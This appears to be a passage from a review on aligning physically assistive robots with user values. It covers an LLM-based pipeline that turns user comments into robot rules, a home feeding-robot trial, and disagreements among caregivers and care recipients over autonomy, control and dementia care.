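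Shankar and colleagues' system interprets a comment in three stages. A language model first relates the comment to the person's background and the phase of the task, using concepts from occupational therapy. It then infers a default setting and any exceptions, with a reason for each. For example, it might infer that the robot should normally keep a medium distance but stay farther away when approaching from the side, because side approaches made the person uncomfortable. Finally, the model turns these rules into a series of yes-or-no questions that a robot can follow. The system repeats the process ten times, and a different language model selects the version with the fewest structural faults.

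Participants mostly agreed that the resulting settings suited them and that they would use such a robot. Three occupational therapists judged that the rules reflected what people had said and avoided physical risks. Two experts checked all 42 inferred preferences and found that the final rules correctly included each one. This check can detect errors in turning preferences into rules, but not preferences that the model inferred wrongly.

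The robot never carried out the rules. Participants judged a plan based on their own comments and had no other plan to compare it with. A stronger test would let each person try their own settings and somebody else's without being told which was which. The experiment also left out feeding and handing over objects, and people may react differently to these than to a video.

The therapists marked the system down for not adjusting some settings based on a user's diagnosis before she had said anything. Participants in the restaurant study might have disputed this criticism. Adjusting settings this way could protect a user who doesn't know that a risk exists, but it would also make the robot act on an assumption about people with her condition when she could have told it what she wanted.

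### Plans that changed during use

Before his week-long trial at home, Ko set himself five goals. He managed to feed himself while watching television, eat alongside a caregiver, and eat while a caregiver did other work. He couldn't manage the other two, which were to have breakfast and a snack while working at his computer. He had to watch the robot, so he couldn't read at the same time, and he types by dictation, so he couldn't type while chewing.

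By the end of the week he had changed his mind about working through meals and said that eating was worth his attention. He may have discovered what he really preferred, or he may have adjusted to what the robot could do. The difference matters for assistive value alignment, but observing his later meals wouldn't show which had happened.

The researchers also influenced Ko. He said that if they hadn't been waiting, he would have left the plate out all day, taking a bite and then working for half an hour before the next. The researchers learned only from the interview that he would have preferred a slower meal, so observing use is not automatically a better guide to a person's wishes than interviewing them.

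The robot's abilities could also change what Ko was served. One of his caregivers said they would have to choose foods that he liked and the robot could pick up. Ko expected to use it for pizza but not for ramen, which it couldn't handle well. Caregivers who shop for foods the robot can handle could therefore narrow his diet, much as the robot in the earlier example did by repeatedly offering bread.

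### When caregivers and care recipients disagree

Caregivers can overrule a person's wish to use a robot by not setting it up. One of Ko's caregivers said that when Ko is in a rush, they have no time to prepare the robot and have to feed him themselves. Ko thought this would be reasonable if the robot took too long. Other users might not give their families that choice. But in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, 18 of 20 caregivers strongly opposed using a robot to care for an older relative, even for a few hours. A relative who wanted one would probably have to persuade the family first.

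The most direct evidence about conflicting goals concerns a social robot, which talks to people but doesn't feed or lift them. In *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, researchers asked care-home residents, relatives, caregivers and others what the robot should do if a resident refuses to go to a therapy session. All groups thought the resident's autonomy should take priority over care, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to encourage the resident before accepting the refusal.

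Pushing also makes a resident's answer harder to interpret. If she agrees after the third reminder, she may have changed her mind about therapy or may want the robot to stop asking. The agreement on autonomy was weaker when safety was at stake. One caregiver said that in some situations residents should not be allowed to return to their rooms alone, whatever they preferred. Civit and colleagues' argumentation method could represent both views, but someone would still have to decide how much weight to give each.

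People also disagree about control over the robot. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older people who had met a robot rated being able to control it and switch it off more highly than caregivers did. The paper also cites earlier studies in which caregivers disagreed about whether older people should be in charge of a robot, mainly because of safety. Potential users interviewed for *A robotic shower system* thought of autonomy as having as much choice as possible, including when to shower and for how long.

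Members of the public interviewed for *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and robots in healthcare in the general population* said that older patients should decide for themselves whether to use a robot. *When Should We Use Care Robots?* argues philosophically for a similar position. One person may see being lifted out of bed as a practical job that a machine can do, while another sees it as a moment of human care. If both views are legitimate, no further fact about lifting can settle the disagreement, so the person who needs lifting should decide. The argument applies most clearly to mentally competent people, and even for them it leaves open where their autonomy ends.

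Dementia makes it harder to choose how a robot should respond. In interviews for *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection* (2026), caregivers described choosing not to correct a disoriented person, partly to keep the situation calm. Ten participants wanted the robot to alert a caregiver in some cases, depending on things like the time of day and how severe the disorientation was. Even if a robot correctly detects that someone is confused about where she is, it may be unclear whether it should correct her, call someone or leave her alone. One participant said the robot should know whether the person "likes being told or asked".

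None of these studies observed a physically assistive robot receiving conflicting instructions from a caregiver and the person it was helping. One of Kashyap and colleagues' participants imagined an aide at the restaurant who could correct the robot when it misunderstood, because the aide would know the diner's wants and history better than the robot would. An aide who says "she wants the soup" could be passing on the diner's wish or substituting their own. If the diner has just asked for melon, the robot can check with her before it moves.
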